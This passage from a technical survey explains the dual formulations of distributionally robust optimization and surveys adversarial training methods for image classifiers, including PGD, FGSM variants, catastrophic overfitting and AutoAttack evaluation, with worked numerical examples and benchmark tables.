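Storing one weight per example takes little memory, even for ImageNet, but the weights depend on one another. When one example's loss rises, its weight grows and all the others shrink, including those outside the batch. Qi, Guo and colleagues (2020) add in *An Online Method for A Class of Distributionally Robust Optimization* that methods storing the weights usually have to draw examples in proportion to them. Drawing examples uniformly is simpler, but the gradient's variance can then be $N$ times as large. Duality avoids these problems by replacing the $N$ weights with one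 or two shared numbers.

### The worst half of four losses

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and no weight may exceed 1/2, twice the normal weight of 1/4. The adversary puts 1/2 on each of the two largest losses, so the worst case is $(3 + 10)/2 = 6.5$. In general, with $N$ examples and a cap of $1/(\alpha N)$, the worst case is the average of the largest fraction $\alpha$ of the losses, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

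The dual has the same form as the one for the worst subset in *Holistic Deep Learning*. Eliminating its per-example variables in the same way leaves one shared number, the threshold $\eta$:

$$\min_\eta \; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\, \ell_i - \eta).$$

In the example, $\eta = 3$ gives $3 + 7/2 = 6.5$, and so does any other threshold between 2 and 3. By weak duality, the remaining thresholds can only give values that are too high, such as 8 at $\eta = 0$ and 7.5 at $\eta = 5$.

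Gradient descent can train the threshold $\eta$ along with the model. If a randomly drawn example has a loss below $\eta$, it contributes nothing to the model's gradient, and $\eta$ falls by one learning rate. If its loss is above $\eta$, its gradient is multiplied by $1/\alpha$, and $\eta$ rises by $1/\alpha - 1$ learning rates. These steps balance when a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses exceed $\eta$. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that for convex losses the number of steps needed doesn't depend on $N$ but grows with $1/\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, about 99% of examples have no effect on the model, and the gradients of the rest are multiplied by 100.

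### KL and chi-squared limits

A cap tends to push most examples' weights to either zero or the maximum. A divergence, which measures how far the weights are from uniform, changes them more gradually. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_i q_i \log(N q_i)$, and the chi-squared divergence is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (N q_i - 1)^2$. We can either subtract the divergence, multiplied by a penalty strength $\lambda$, from the adversary's objective or require the divergence to be at most $\rho$.

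The table gives the equivalent objectives, which follow from a general dual in Levy and colleagues' paper. $M[\cdot]$ is the average over the dataset, and $(z)_+$ means $\max(0, z)$.

| Restriction on the weights | Equivalent objective | Shared numbers to minimize over |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1/(\alpha N)$ | $\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} M[(\ell - \eta)_+]$ | $\eta$ |
| KL penalty | $\lambda \log M[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$ | none |
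| KL limit | $\lambda \log M[e^{\ell/\lambda}] + \lambda\rho$ | $\lambda$ |
| Chi-squared penalty | $\eta + \frac{\lambda}{2} + \frac{1}{2\lambda} M[(\ell - \eta)_+^2]$ | $\eta$ |
| Chi-squared limit | $\eta + \sqrt{(1 + 2\rho)\, M[(\ell - \eta)_+^2]}$ | $\eta$ |

Under a KL penalty, the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. For the four losses and $\lambda = 5$, they are 0.10, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.62, and the objective is 5.46. The objective approaches the ordinary average, 4, as $\lambda$ grows, and the largest loss, 10, as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

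A chi-squared limit of $\rho = 0.5$ is just large enough to allow the worst-half weights. The best threshold is 0.46, and the worst case is 7.54, which is higher than 6.5 because the adversary can put a weight of 0.67 on the largest loss. This worst case equals the average loss, 4, plus the standard deviation of the losses, 3.54. Whenever all the weights stay positive, the worst case is the average plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, so this training penalizes uneven losses.

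The chi-squared limit is awkward for stochastic gradients because its objective has a dataset average inside a square root. The general dual avoids the square root by keeping the limit's multiplier, $\nu$, as a second shared number. But this form divides by $\nu$, so each example counts $(\ell_i - \eta)_+/\nu$ times as much as in nominal training, and the best $\nu$ shrinks as the losses become more alike. At $\nu = 0.01$, an error of 0.1 in $\eta$ can change an example's weight by ten times the nominal weight.

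Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, report that gradient descent on this form failed in extensive simulations, even when they kept $\nu$ above a slowly shrinking minimum. *Efficient Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) also found that the multiplier is likely to approach zero. For the chi-squared case, it describes a more stable alternative that finds the exact worst weights by a one-dimensional bisection search. But that search needs the loss of every example, so each model update takes a full pass over the data.

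### Why minibatches underestimate the worst case

Finding the worst-case weights within each minibatch takes less computation. It requires only a sort or a short search over the batch's losses and carries nothing over to the next step, but the result is biased.

Suppose each batch contains two of the four losses, drawn with replacement. The worst half of a batch is the larger of its two losses, which averages 5.75 over the 16 equally likely draws, while the true value for the dataset is 6.5. The batch average is lower because each batch gets its own best threshold. With a fixed threshold of 3, the batch objectives would average exactly 6.5, and choosing a new threshold for each batch can only lower them. The average batch objective is therefore never above the true worst case, so it can't be used as a robustness guarantee. Checking the model properly takes one forward pass over the whole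 dataset with the weights frozen, and then a single sort or search.

Levy and colleagues proved upper bounds on this bias. For losses between 0 and $B$ and batches of size $n$, it is at most of order $B/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for CVaR, $B\sqrt{(1 + \rho)(\log n)/n}$ for a chi-squared limit and $B^2/(\lambda n)$ for a chi-squared penalty. A batch four times as large therefore halves the CVaR bound and quarters the penalty bound. None of these bounds depends on the size of the dataset. If the losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias falls in proportion to $1/n$ for all these objectives. The bounds also hold for neural networks, but the accompanying results on the number of training steps assume convex losses.

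The CVaR bound is not very informative when $\alpha n$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a batch of 50, training uses only the worst example in the batch.

Levy and colleagues also tested a multilevel estimator, which removes nearly all the bias. It computes the gradient on a small batch and adds a correction, which is the gradient on a larger batch minus the average of the gradients on that batch's two halves. It draws the larger batch's size at random and gives more weight to corrections from very large batches because they are rare. This estimator has the best possible theoretical rate for CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, up to logarithmic factors, but in the experiments its gradients were so noisy that it was slower than ordinary minibatches.

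The experiments used linear classifiers trained on features from pretrained networks. One task was ImageNet, and the other mixed the 60,000 MNIST images with 600 images of typed digits. The table shows how long training with a chi-squared penalty took on four CPUs to get within 2% of the best training loss.

| Batch size | ImageNet, minutes | ImageNet, epochs | Digits, minutes | Digits, epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
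| 10 | 850 | 7 | not reached | not reached |
| 50 | 116 | 5 | 24 | 107 |
| 500 | 29 | 5 | 5.8 | 104 |
| 5,000 | 16.5 | 5 | 4.4 | 131 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Full dataset | 380 | 180 | 37 | 1,680 |

The bias was small for almost every batch size above 10, and much smaller than the worst-case bounds. The main exception was the chi-squared limit on the digits data. Small batches needed hardly any more epochs on ImageNet, so they were slow mostly because of software overhead and poor parallelism.

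On the digits, DRO cut the loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% compared with well-tuned nominal training, with almost no effect on the average. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about four percentage points, but average accuracy fell by about one point and the average loss rose by up to 10%. Levy and colleagues' PyTorch code works with the library's ordinary optimizers and any model, so trying the method on a deep network takes little programming.

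### Keeping the weights, or one running average

Namkoong and Duchi keep all $N$ weights but update them with little computation. At each step, their method draws one example according to the current weights and takes a gradient step on that example's loss. It then raises the example's weight by an amount proportional to the loss divided by the current weight. Dividing by the weight corrects for how often the method draws the example, and a minimum weight keeps the quotient from becoming enormous.

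The method then has to project the weights back onto the permitted set, which changes all of them. But apart from weights held at the minimum, the projection multiplies every weight by the same factor and adds the same constant. A balanced search tree can store these two numbers once, along with running sums for each branch, so an update takes time proportional to $\log N$. On a collection of 723,969 news documents, an update visits about 20 levels of the tree instead of changing every weight. The method quickly got within about 2% of the best objective on this collection, although gradient descent on the full dataset eventually did better.

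Its guarantee is for convex losses and small uncertainty sets. Levy and colleagues note that the number of steps grows with $\rho N$, so the method works best when the radius $\rho$ is around $1/N$. Namkoong and Duchi chose radii of this size because they wanted confidence bounds on a model's average loss, which tighten as data accumulates. Protecting against a population that differs from the one that produced the training data requires a radius that doesn't shrink with $N$.

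Qi and colleagues store no example weights. They use a KL penalty, for which the gradient of the objective is

$$\frac{M[e^{\ell/\lambda}\, \nabla \ell]}{M[e^{\ell/\lambda}]}.$$

The denominator is a single number for the whole dataset, and their method, RECOVER, keeps a running estimate of it. Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and a batch contains only the losses 1 and 2 from the earlier example. Normalizing the weights within the batch would make these two easy examples count 0.90 and 1.10 times as much as in nominal training. The denominator for the full dataset is 2.98, so they should count only 0.41 and 0.50 times as much.

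RECOVER also keeps a running estimate of the numerator, which is as large as the model. To adjust both estimates for the latest change in the model, it evaluates each new batch at the model's old and new weights, so it needs two backward passes per step. Its memory use doesn't depend on $N$, and it works with streaming data.

On iNaturalist, a set of 265,213 photographs of 1,010 species, RECOVER trained an Inception-V3 network more than twice as fast as the competing methods and saved days of computation. On a dataset of 3,000 images, a method that stored all the weights was just as fast. Qi and colleagues also removed most of the examples from half the classes in image datasets and compared RECOVER with nominal training. RECOVER had higher test accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.3 percentage points. When they fine-tuned large pretrained networks on imbalanced data, the gain was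 about one point. These gains are modest, and the robust method had an extra setting, $\lambda$, to tune.

All these reweighting methods have two problems. If the loss of 10 in the example came from a wrong label, the KL penalty would give 62% of the weight to a mislabeled data point. The second problem is that a large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly. All the losses are then close to zero, so reweighting them hardly changes the objective, even if the network does badly on a rare group at test time. Regularization or early stopping can keep the training losses informative.

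Qi and colleagues left open how to handle a KL limit, rather than a penalty, without storing the weights. *Stochastic Constrained DRO with a Complexity Independent of Sample Size* (2022) solved this for convex and nonconvex losses. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers a broader family of limits that includes chi-squared. It uses subsampling, and the amount of computation it needs also doesn't depend on the dataset's size.

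When the possible shifts are known in advance, the adversary can weight whole groups of examples. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) corrupted MNIST images in four ways and gave each kind of corruption one weight, so the adversary chose four weights instead of one for each of 55,000 images. Each round trains a network on the current mixture, then raises the weights of the corruptions with the highest losses. The final classifier averages the predictions of the networks from all the rounds. With $m$ corruptions, $T$ rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee has an error of at most $\sqrt{2 \log(m)/T}$, which grows slowly with $m$. But reducing this bound to 0.1 with four corruptions requires training 278 networks, one per round.

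### When examples can move

Limiting the Wasserstein distance lets the adversary move examples, so it can prepare a model for inputs that are missing from the training set, which reweighting can't do. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of $\varepsilon$, the adversary can move every example by $\varepsilon$, or move a tenth of them by $10\varepsilon$ and leave the rest alone.

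Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, applied this to a linear classifier. Moving an input costs the distance moved, and changing its label costs $\kappa$. The dual has one shared multiplier, $\lambda$, which is the price of each unit of movement:

$$\min_{w,\,\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max_{x',\,y'} \big[\ell(w, x', y') - \lambda \cdot \text{cost of moving } (x_i, y_i) \text{ to } (x', y')\big].$$

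The inner maximization is easy because the logistic loss can rise by at most $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. If $\lambda$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, moving an input never pays. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the adversary can gain without limit by moving the input ever farther. The only remaining choice is whether to change the label. Writing $m_i = y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ for the margin, the counterpart is

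$$\min_{w,\lambda,s} \; \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log(1 + e^{-m_i}) \le s_i, \;\; \log(1 + e^{m_i}) - \lambda\kappa \le s_i, \;\; \|w\|_* \le \lambda.$$

This formulation has one bound variable and two constraints per example. A conic solver can handle it, since the logarithmic constraints fit a standard cone type. The bound variables can also be eliminated. The two logarithms differ by exactly $m_i$, so the best $s_i$ is the ordinary loss plus $\max(0,\, m_i - \lambda\kappa)$. With $\lambda = 3$ and $\kappa = 1$, an example with a margin of 5 adds 2 to the sum on top of its ordinary loss, because the adversary gains 5 by changing its label and incurs a penalty of 3.

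If labels can't change, the problem reduces to the average loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which is ordinary regularized logistic regression. For $w = (2, -1)$, an L-infinity distance and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3. The box constraint also gave 0.3, but subtracted it from the margin. Here it is added to the average loss, because the adversary can move a tiny share of the data extremely far, to where the loss rises most steeply. This penalty is too pessimistic for data with a fixed range, such as pixels.

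Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) proved in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that, under mild assumptions, many other Wasserstein problems become finite convex programs, and often linear programs. Before that, people had to use much slower global optimization methods.

General solvers can handle these programs only when the dataset is small. With 1,000 examples, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues needed 9.2 seconds to solve the robust problem, compared with 4.2 seconds for regularized logistic regression and 2.1 seconds for nominal training. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Li, Huang and So, 2019) introduced a specialized solver that reached the same accuracy up to 800 times as fast as the standard solver.

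Their solver searches for $\lambda$ separately from $w$. For one common choice of distance, they proved that the best $\lambda$ is at most $0.2785/\varepsilon$, so a golden-section search can find it. Each step cuts the remaining interval by 38%, and ten steps narrow it to less than 1% of its original length. For each trial $\lambda$, a variant of ADMM finds the best $w$. It stores two numbers per example, a copy of the margin and a multiplier, and updates them all at every iteration. This is fast for a linear model, but a deep network would need a pass over the whole dataset at every iteration.

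More detailed uncertainty sets can make the problem grow again. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (2024) requires the worst distribution to be close to both the training data and a second dataset. This rules out some implausible distributions, but the reformulation has constraints for every pair of examples from the two datasets, which means a million pairs if each dataset has 1,000 examples.

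### One shared price and a search for every example

For a neural network, the maximization over $x'$ has no formula. In 2018, Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi proposed fixing the price of movement in advance, here written $\gamma$, and training on the average of

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(\theta, x', y_i) - \gamma\, c(x_i, x'),$$

where $c$ is the cost of moving the input, for example the squared distance. All the examples share $\gamma$, and training finds each $x'$ afresh by a few gradient steps, so it stores no per-example variables.

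Piat, Fadili and colleagues explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Regularized Robust Optimization* when this search is reliable. If the loss has limited curvature and the cost has enough curvature, a large $\gamma$ makes the inner problem concave, so gradient steps can find the true maximum. For a squared Euclidean distance and a loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most 4, any $\gamma$ above 2 is enough. Networks with ReLU units don't satisfy the condition on the loss, because their gradients jump whenever a unit switches on or off.

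A fixed $\gamma$ doesn't correspond to a radius chosen in advance. By weak duality, adding $\gamma r^2$ to the average gives a valid bound for any root-mean-square movement $r$, but how tight it is depends on $r$. Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 3 as a one-dimensional input moves. At $r = 0.1$, the worst case raises the loss by 0.3. With $\gamma = 5$, the adversary moves the input by 0.3 and gains 0.45 after subtracting the penalty, so the bound on the increase is $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5$. The same $\gamma$ gives an exact bound at $r = 0.3$, where the bound and the worst-case increase are both 0.9. Finding the right $\gamma$ for a given radius can mean training the network several times.

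Piat and colleagues avoid both $\gamma$ and the gradient search. They replace the Wasserstein limit with a separate ball around each example, and prove that the resulting error shrinks with the radius. They then replace the maximum over the ball with a smooth average over random changes, with much more weight on harmful ones, as the KL penalty does for harmful examples. The method is guaranteed to converge without requiring concavity, but it may need very many samples for images. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image affect a linear score equally, a random change within an L-infinity ball typically has about 2% of the effect of the worst change, and the most harmful of 1,000 random changes has about 7%.

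For small radii, a gradient penalty can replace the search altogether. García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks*, prove that if the loss has bounded second derivatives, the worst case within a Wasserstein radius $r$ is

$$M[\ell] + r\,\big(M[\|\nabla_x \ell\|_*^{\,q}]\big)^{1/q}$$

plus an error of order $r^2$. The exponent $q$ depends on how the limit counts movement. If it restricts the largest movement of any example, $q = 1$ and the penalty is an ordinary average, the same as in the linearized loss that Bertsimas and colleagues used as a baseline. If it restricts the root-mean-square movement, $q = 2$ and the penalty is the square root of a dataset average. Minibatches then underestimate it for the same reason that they underestimate the KL objective, and a running average of the squared gradient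 norms would reduce the bias at the cost of one stored number.

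## Recomputing the worst input for every batch

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximization directly, without a dual problem. The added variable is the change $\delta$, which has one number per input value. For each batch, the training code searches for changes that raise the loss, updates the weights on the changed inputs, and discards the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a batch of 128 images needs 393,216 numbers, or 1.6 MB, however large the dataset is. Random crops cause no mismatch because each search starts from the image the network receives. Streaming data works for the same reason.

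However, training takes much more computation and gives no guarantee. Imperfect multipliers overestimate the worst-case loss, but an imperfect search underestimates it, because the search finds a permitted change whose loss is below the maximum.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a training method. For an L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon$, it works as follows:

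1. Start from a random $\delta$ in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every entry of $\delta$ by a step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, and clip the changed image to the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken $K$ steps, then update the weights on the changed input.

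The method uses only the sign because, for a linear function, the worst change in an L-infinity ball moves every input value as far as the ball allows.

Taking several steps helps on the one-input network whose worst gap aRUB underestimated. The true worst gap was 0.3, at $x = 0.2$, but aRUB estimated 0.1. Four PGD steps of 0.05, starting from zero, reach $x = 0.2$. PGD evaluates the real network at each new point, so it accounts for the hidden unit that switches on along the way.

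PGD can still stop at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly equal losses. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks wouldn't find changes with much higher loss, although they couldn't rule out rare, isolated ones.

Training on MNIST used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 at a radius of 0.3. Training on CIFAR-10 used seven steps of 2 gray levels at a radius of 8 (out of 255). The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Network size also mattered. Some small networks that learned well under nominal training predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD.

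### Danskin's theorem

The worst change depends on the weights, so one might expect backpropagation to have to go through the whole search. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, makes this unnecessary. Write the worst-case loss on one example as

$$\rho(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{U}} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

Suppose that $\mathcal{U}$ is closed and bounded, that the loss and its gradient with respect to the weights are continuous, and that only one change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum. Then

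$$\nabla \rho(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta, x + \delta^*, y),$$

where the right side treats $\delta^*$ as a constant. This is the same shortcut that the envelope theorem gave for optimization layers. For a positive example in the linear case with $w = (2, -1)$ and a box of radius 0.1, this formula and the derivative of the robust counterpart both give $x + (-0.1, 0.1)$ as the gradient of the worst margin. In code, the search can therefore discard its intermediate results after each step, and memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

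Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients of a ReLU network jump when units switch on or off, and that PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They used the formula anyway, and the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

An inexact search can make training miss an example that should update the weights. Suppose the linear classifier has a margin of 1.2 on some example, and the worst change lowers it to 0.9, for a hinge loss of 0.1. A search that gets only halfway finds a margin of 1.05, where the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the weights don't change. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes the same failure, in which a suboptimal point gives a zero direction and training stalls.

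Even when the search for the worst input is exact, the resulting training step can raise the worst-case loss if several changes to the input are equally bad. Suppose two changes tie for the worst loss, and their gradients with respect to the weights are $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$. For small $\eta$, subtracting $\eta$ times the first gradient from the weights lowers the first loss by $5\eta$ but raises the second, and therefore the worst case, by $3\eta$. Stepping against the average gradient, $(0, 1)$, would lower both losses. Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample of this kind to a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from Danskin's theorem.

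Latorre and colleagues' alternative finds several adversarial examples for each input and looks for the best combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, a very common design, and they say current theory can't explain why.

### Eleven passes instead of one

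Each search step takes a forward and a backward pass, and so does the weight update. With ten search steps, a batch therefore needs eleven passes in each direction, where nominal training needs one. The slowdown can be larger because adversarial training also takes longer to converge. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured 55 minutes for nominal training on CIFAR-10 and 2,027 minutes for ten-step adversarial training, of which the search took 1,813.

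Taking fewer steps saves time but weakens the result. With three steps, training took 785 minutes, and accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 47.1% to 41.4%. With one step, it took 435 minutes and accuracy was 22.3%. (Methods that replace the search with a formula, such as aRUB, avoid this trade-off.)

### Reusing gradients across repeated batches

The backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the input gradient with little extra computation. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to update the weights and the change to each input together. The method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, so the change can build up over several steps, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes the same as in nominal training. Each new batch starts from the changes left by the previous one, so only one batch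 of changes is kept in memory.

On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, this "free" training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for nominal training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Its accuracy under attack was 46.3%, versus 45.5% for PGD training, and its clean accuracy was about one point lower. On ImageNet, free training took two days on four GPUs, while earlier projects had used 53 and 128 GPUs.

Both too few and too many repeats reduce accuracy. With $m = 2$, the search was too weak, and accuracy under attack was only 33.4%. With a large $m$, the network sees the same few images many times before moving on, which hurts its accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy dropped sharply at large $m$ even in a test that repeated images without adversarial changes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, still uses free training as a substitute for PGD training.

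### One step from a random start

FGSM uses a single step of size $\epsilon$, so training needs two passes per batch. Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained this way at large radii had no robustness to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained much more robust networks by starting from a random point in the ball, taking a step of $1.25\epsilon$ and clipping the result back to the ball.

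On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the network reached 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, after 12 minutes of training. The same network scored 0.0% when the perturbations used in training started at zero. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes. On ImageNet at a radius of 2/255, single-step training reached 43.4% in 12 hours on four GPUs, while free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%.

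Most of the reduction in training time since 2017 came from other changes, though. The original PGD training took 4,966 minutes on Wong and colleagues' hardware. With a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic, PGD training reached 45% accuracy under attack in 17.5 minutes. Switching to a single step cut this to 6.3 minutes.

### Storing changes between epochs

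Zheng and colleagues found that a change to an image computed in one epoch usually still fools the network in the next, because the weights have moved only a little. Their method, ATTA, saves the change for each image and starts the next epoch's search from it, so one step per epoch can be enough. On CIFAR-10, taking one step per epoch for ten epochs produced changes as harmful as those from a fresh 12-step search. Training time fell from 33 hours to about two, with similar robustness.

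ATTA again stores a table with one row per example, which brings back some of the problems of storage. Random crops and flips move an image relative to its saved change, so ATTA records each transformation and reverses it before saving. Early in training, the weights move too quickly for old changes to be useful, so ATTA periodically resets the saved changes. But an outdated row does less damage than outdated multipliers can, because the limits on $\delta$ don't depend on the weights. An old change is still permitted and only gives the search a worse starting point.

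Storage is the bigger problem. A table of changes takes 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10 but 771 GB for ImageNet. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured the GPU memory of about 20 methods on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. Two methods that use information from earlier searches, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-MEP-CS, needed 18.6 GB and 21.2 GB, while the simplest single-step methods needed 4.6 GB. A table of changes for this dataset takes 4.9 GB, so the extra memory would hold about three such tables. The table could be kept in ordinary RAM instead, but data would then have to move between RAM and the GPU at every step.

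### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can go well for many epochs before the model suddenly loses all its robustness. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), it happened around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

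A single full step is guaranteed to find the worst change only if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. Suppose that one input value may move by up to 0.2 and that moving it by $\delta$ raises the loss by $10\delta - 50\delta^2$. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves the value by 0.2, where the loss equals its original value. The worst change is 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.5, and two PGD steps of 0.05 find it. Training against FGSM can therefore produce a network whose loss curves in this way, so that the attack fails even though the network is not robust. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, because the network overfits to the training attack's pattern, which acts as the trigger.

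A random start only delays the collapse, from epoch 20 to epoch 70 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022). Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that it helps by making the average change shorter, not through the randomness itself. When the radius is 8/255, a random start followed by clipping produces an average change about as long as a plain step of 7/255, and the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. With early stopping, a plain step of 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under attack and the random start gave 45.6%. At a radius of 10/255, random-start training collapsed to 0%.

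In the training curves, the collapse looks like good news. Single-step accuracy jumps and clean accuracy rises, and only a multi-step attack reveals the problem. (A gradual decline in robust test accuracy is a separate problem called robust overfitting, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) explains.)

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) examined the collapse at intervals of 100 batches or less. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one early sign was a fall in the cosine of the angle between the single-step and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, less than one epoch. Running a ten-step search on one batch in every 50 should reveal this drop and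 would add only about 10% to the computation. The search has to be strong enough, because a three-step attack with small steps showed accuracy rising to 86%.

Pan argues that training drifts into the collapse by chance, because the training loss changed by at most 7.5% along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the jump in single-step accuracy, which suggests that the network benefits from the collapse. Pan's runs used strong label smoothing, which keeps the loss well above zero even for correct predictions and may have hidden part of that benefit.

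### Preventing the collapse, or recovering from it

The simplest remedy is to test a small batch with PGD during training and stop when accuracy drops. Wong and colleagues did this for FGSM with a zero start and got 38.9% accuracy under attack instead of zero. Training can also continue after a collapse. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches after each collapse, and the network recovered repeatedly.

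Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign penalizes differences in direction between the input gradients at an image and at a random nearby point. This prevents the curvature that defeats FGSM, but it requires double backpropagation. Pan and Yao found that GradAlign took 10 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 7.9 hours for PGD training. N-FGSM needs almost no extra computation. *SORA* (2026) describes it as using larger random noise and skipping the clipping step.

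Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which changes too slowly to follow a sudden collapse. After every epoch, the code measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the code resets the weights to the average. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never dipped more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a dip of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under strong attacks. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.9%.

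The reset needs a training loss that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and changed images. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually collapses too. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none of four collapsed with it, but Pan notes that four runs can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, the held-out accuracy stayed high even though robustness on the test images had disappeared, so the reset would not have been triggered.

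### Testing with a stronger attack

Accuracy measured under attack can only overstate true robustness, and it does so more when the attack is weaker. For example, the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained was 93.2% accurate against PGD with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% accurate against PGD with 100 steps and 20 starts. They also criticized Shaham and colleagues' 2015 result of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. That result relied on FGSM alone, and a perturbation of that size can turn every image gray.

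More steps don't always help, because some networks have gradients that don't point toward harmful changes, a problem called gradient masking. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual test of robustness. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth changes square patches at random without using gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

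The table compares training methods at a radius of 8/255. The results are from Pan and Yao, except for the row on weight resets, which is from Pan. The PGD column shows accuracy under a 50-step attack, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, minutes | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, hours | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 33 | 42.49 | 37.28 | 2.3 | 14.87 |
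| FGSM, random start | 32 | 48.27 | 43.09 | 2.3 | 16.33 |
| Free training | 33 | 48.83 | 44.34 | 2.3 | 13.51 |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 53.07 | 47.77 | 2.3 | 18.79 |
| GradAlign | 94 | 52.87 | 47.99 | 10.0 | 17.87 |
| FGSM-PGI (stored changes) | 44 | 55.82 | 49.89 | 3.1 | 19.55 |
| LIET | 43 | 55.97 | 49.99 | 3.2 | 19.88 |
| Single step with weight resets | 63 | 54.63 | 50.45 | not given | 20.47 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 117 | 54.17 | 50.49 | 7.9 | 19.77 |

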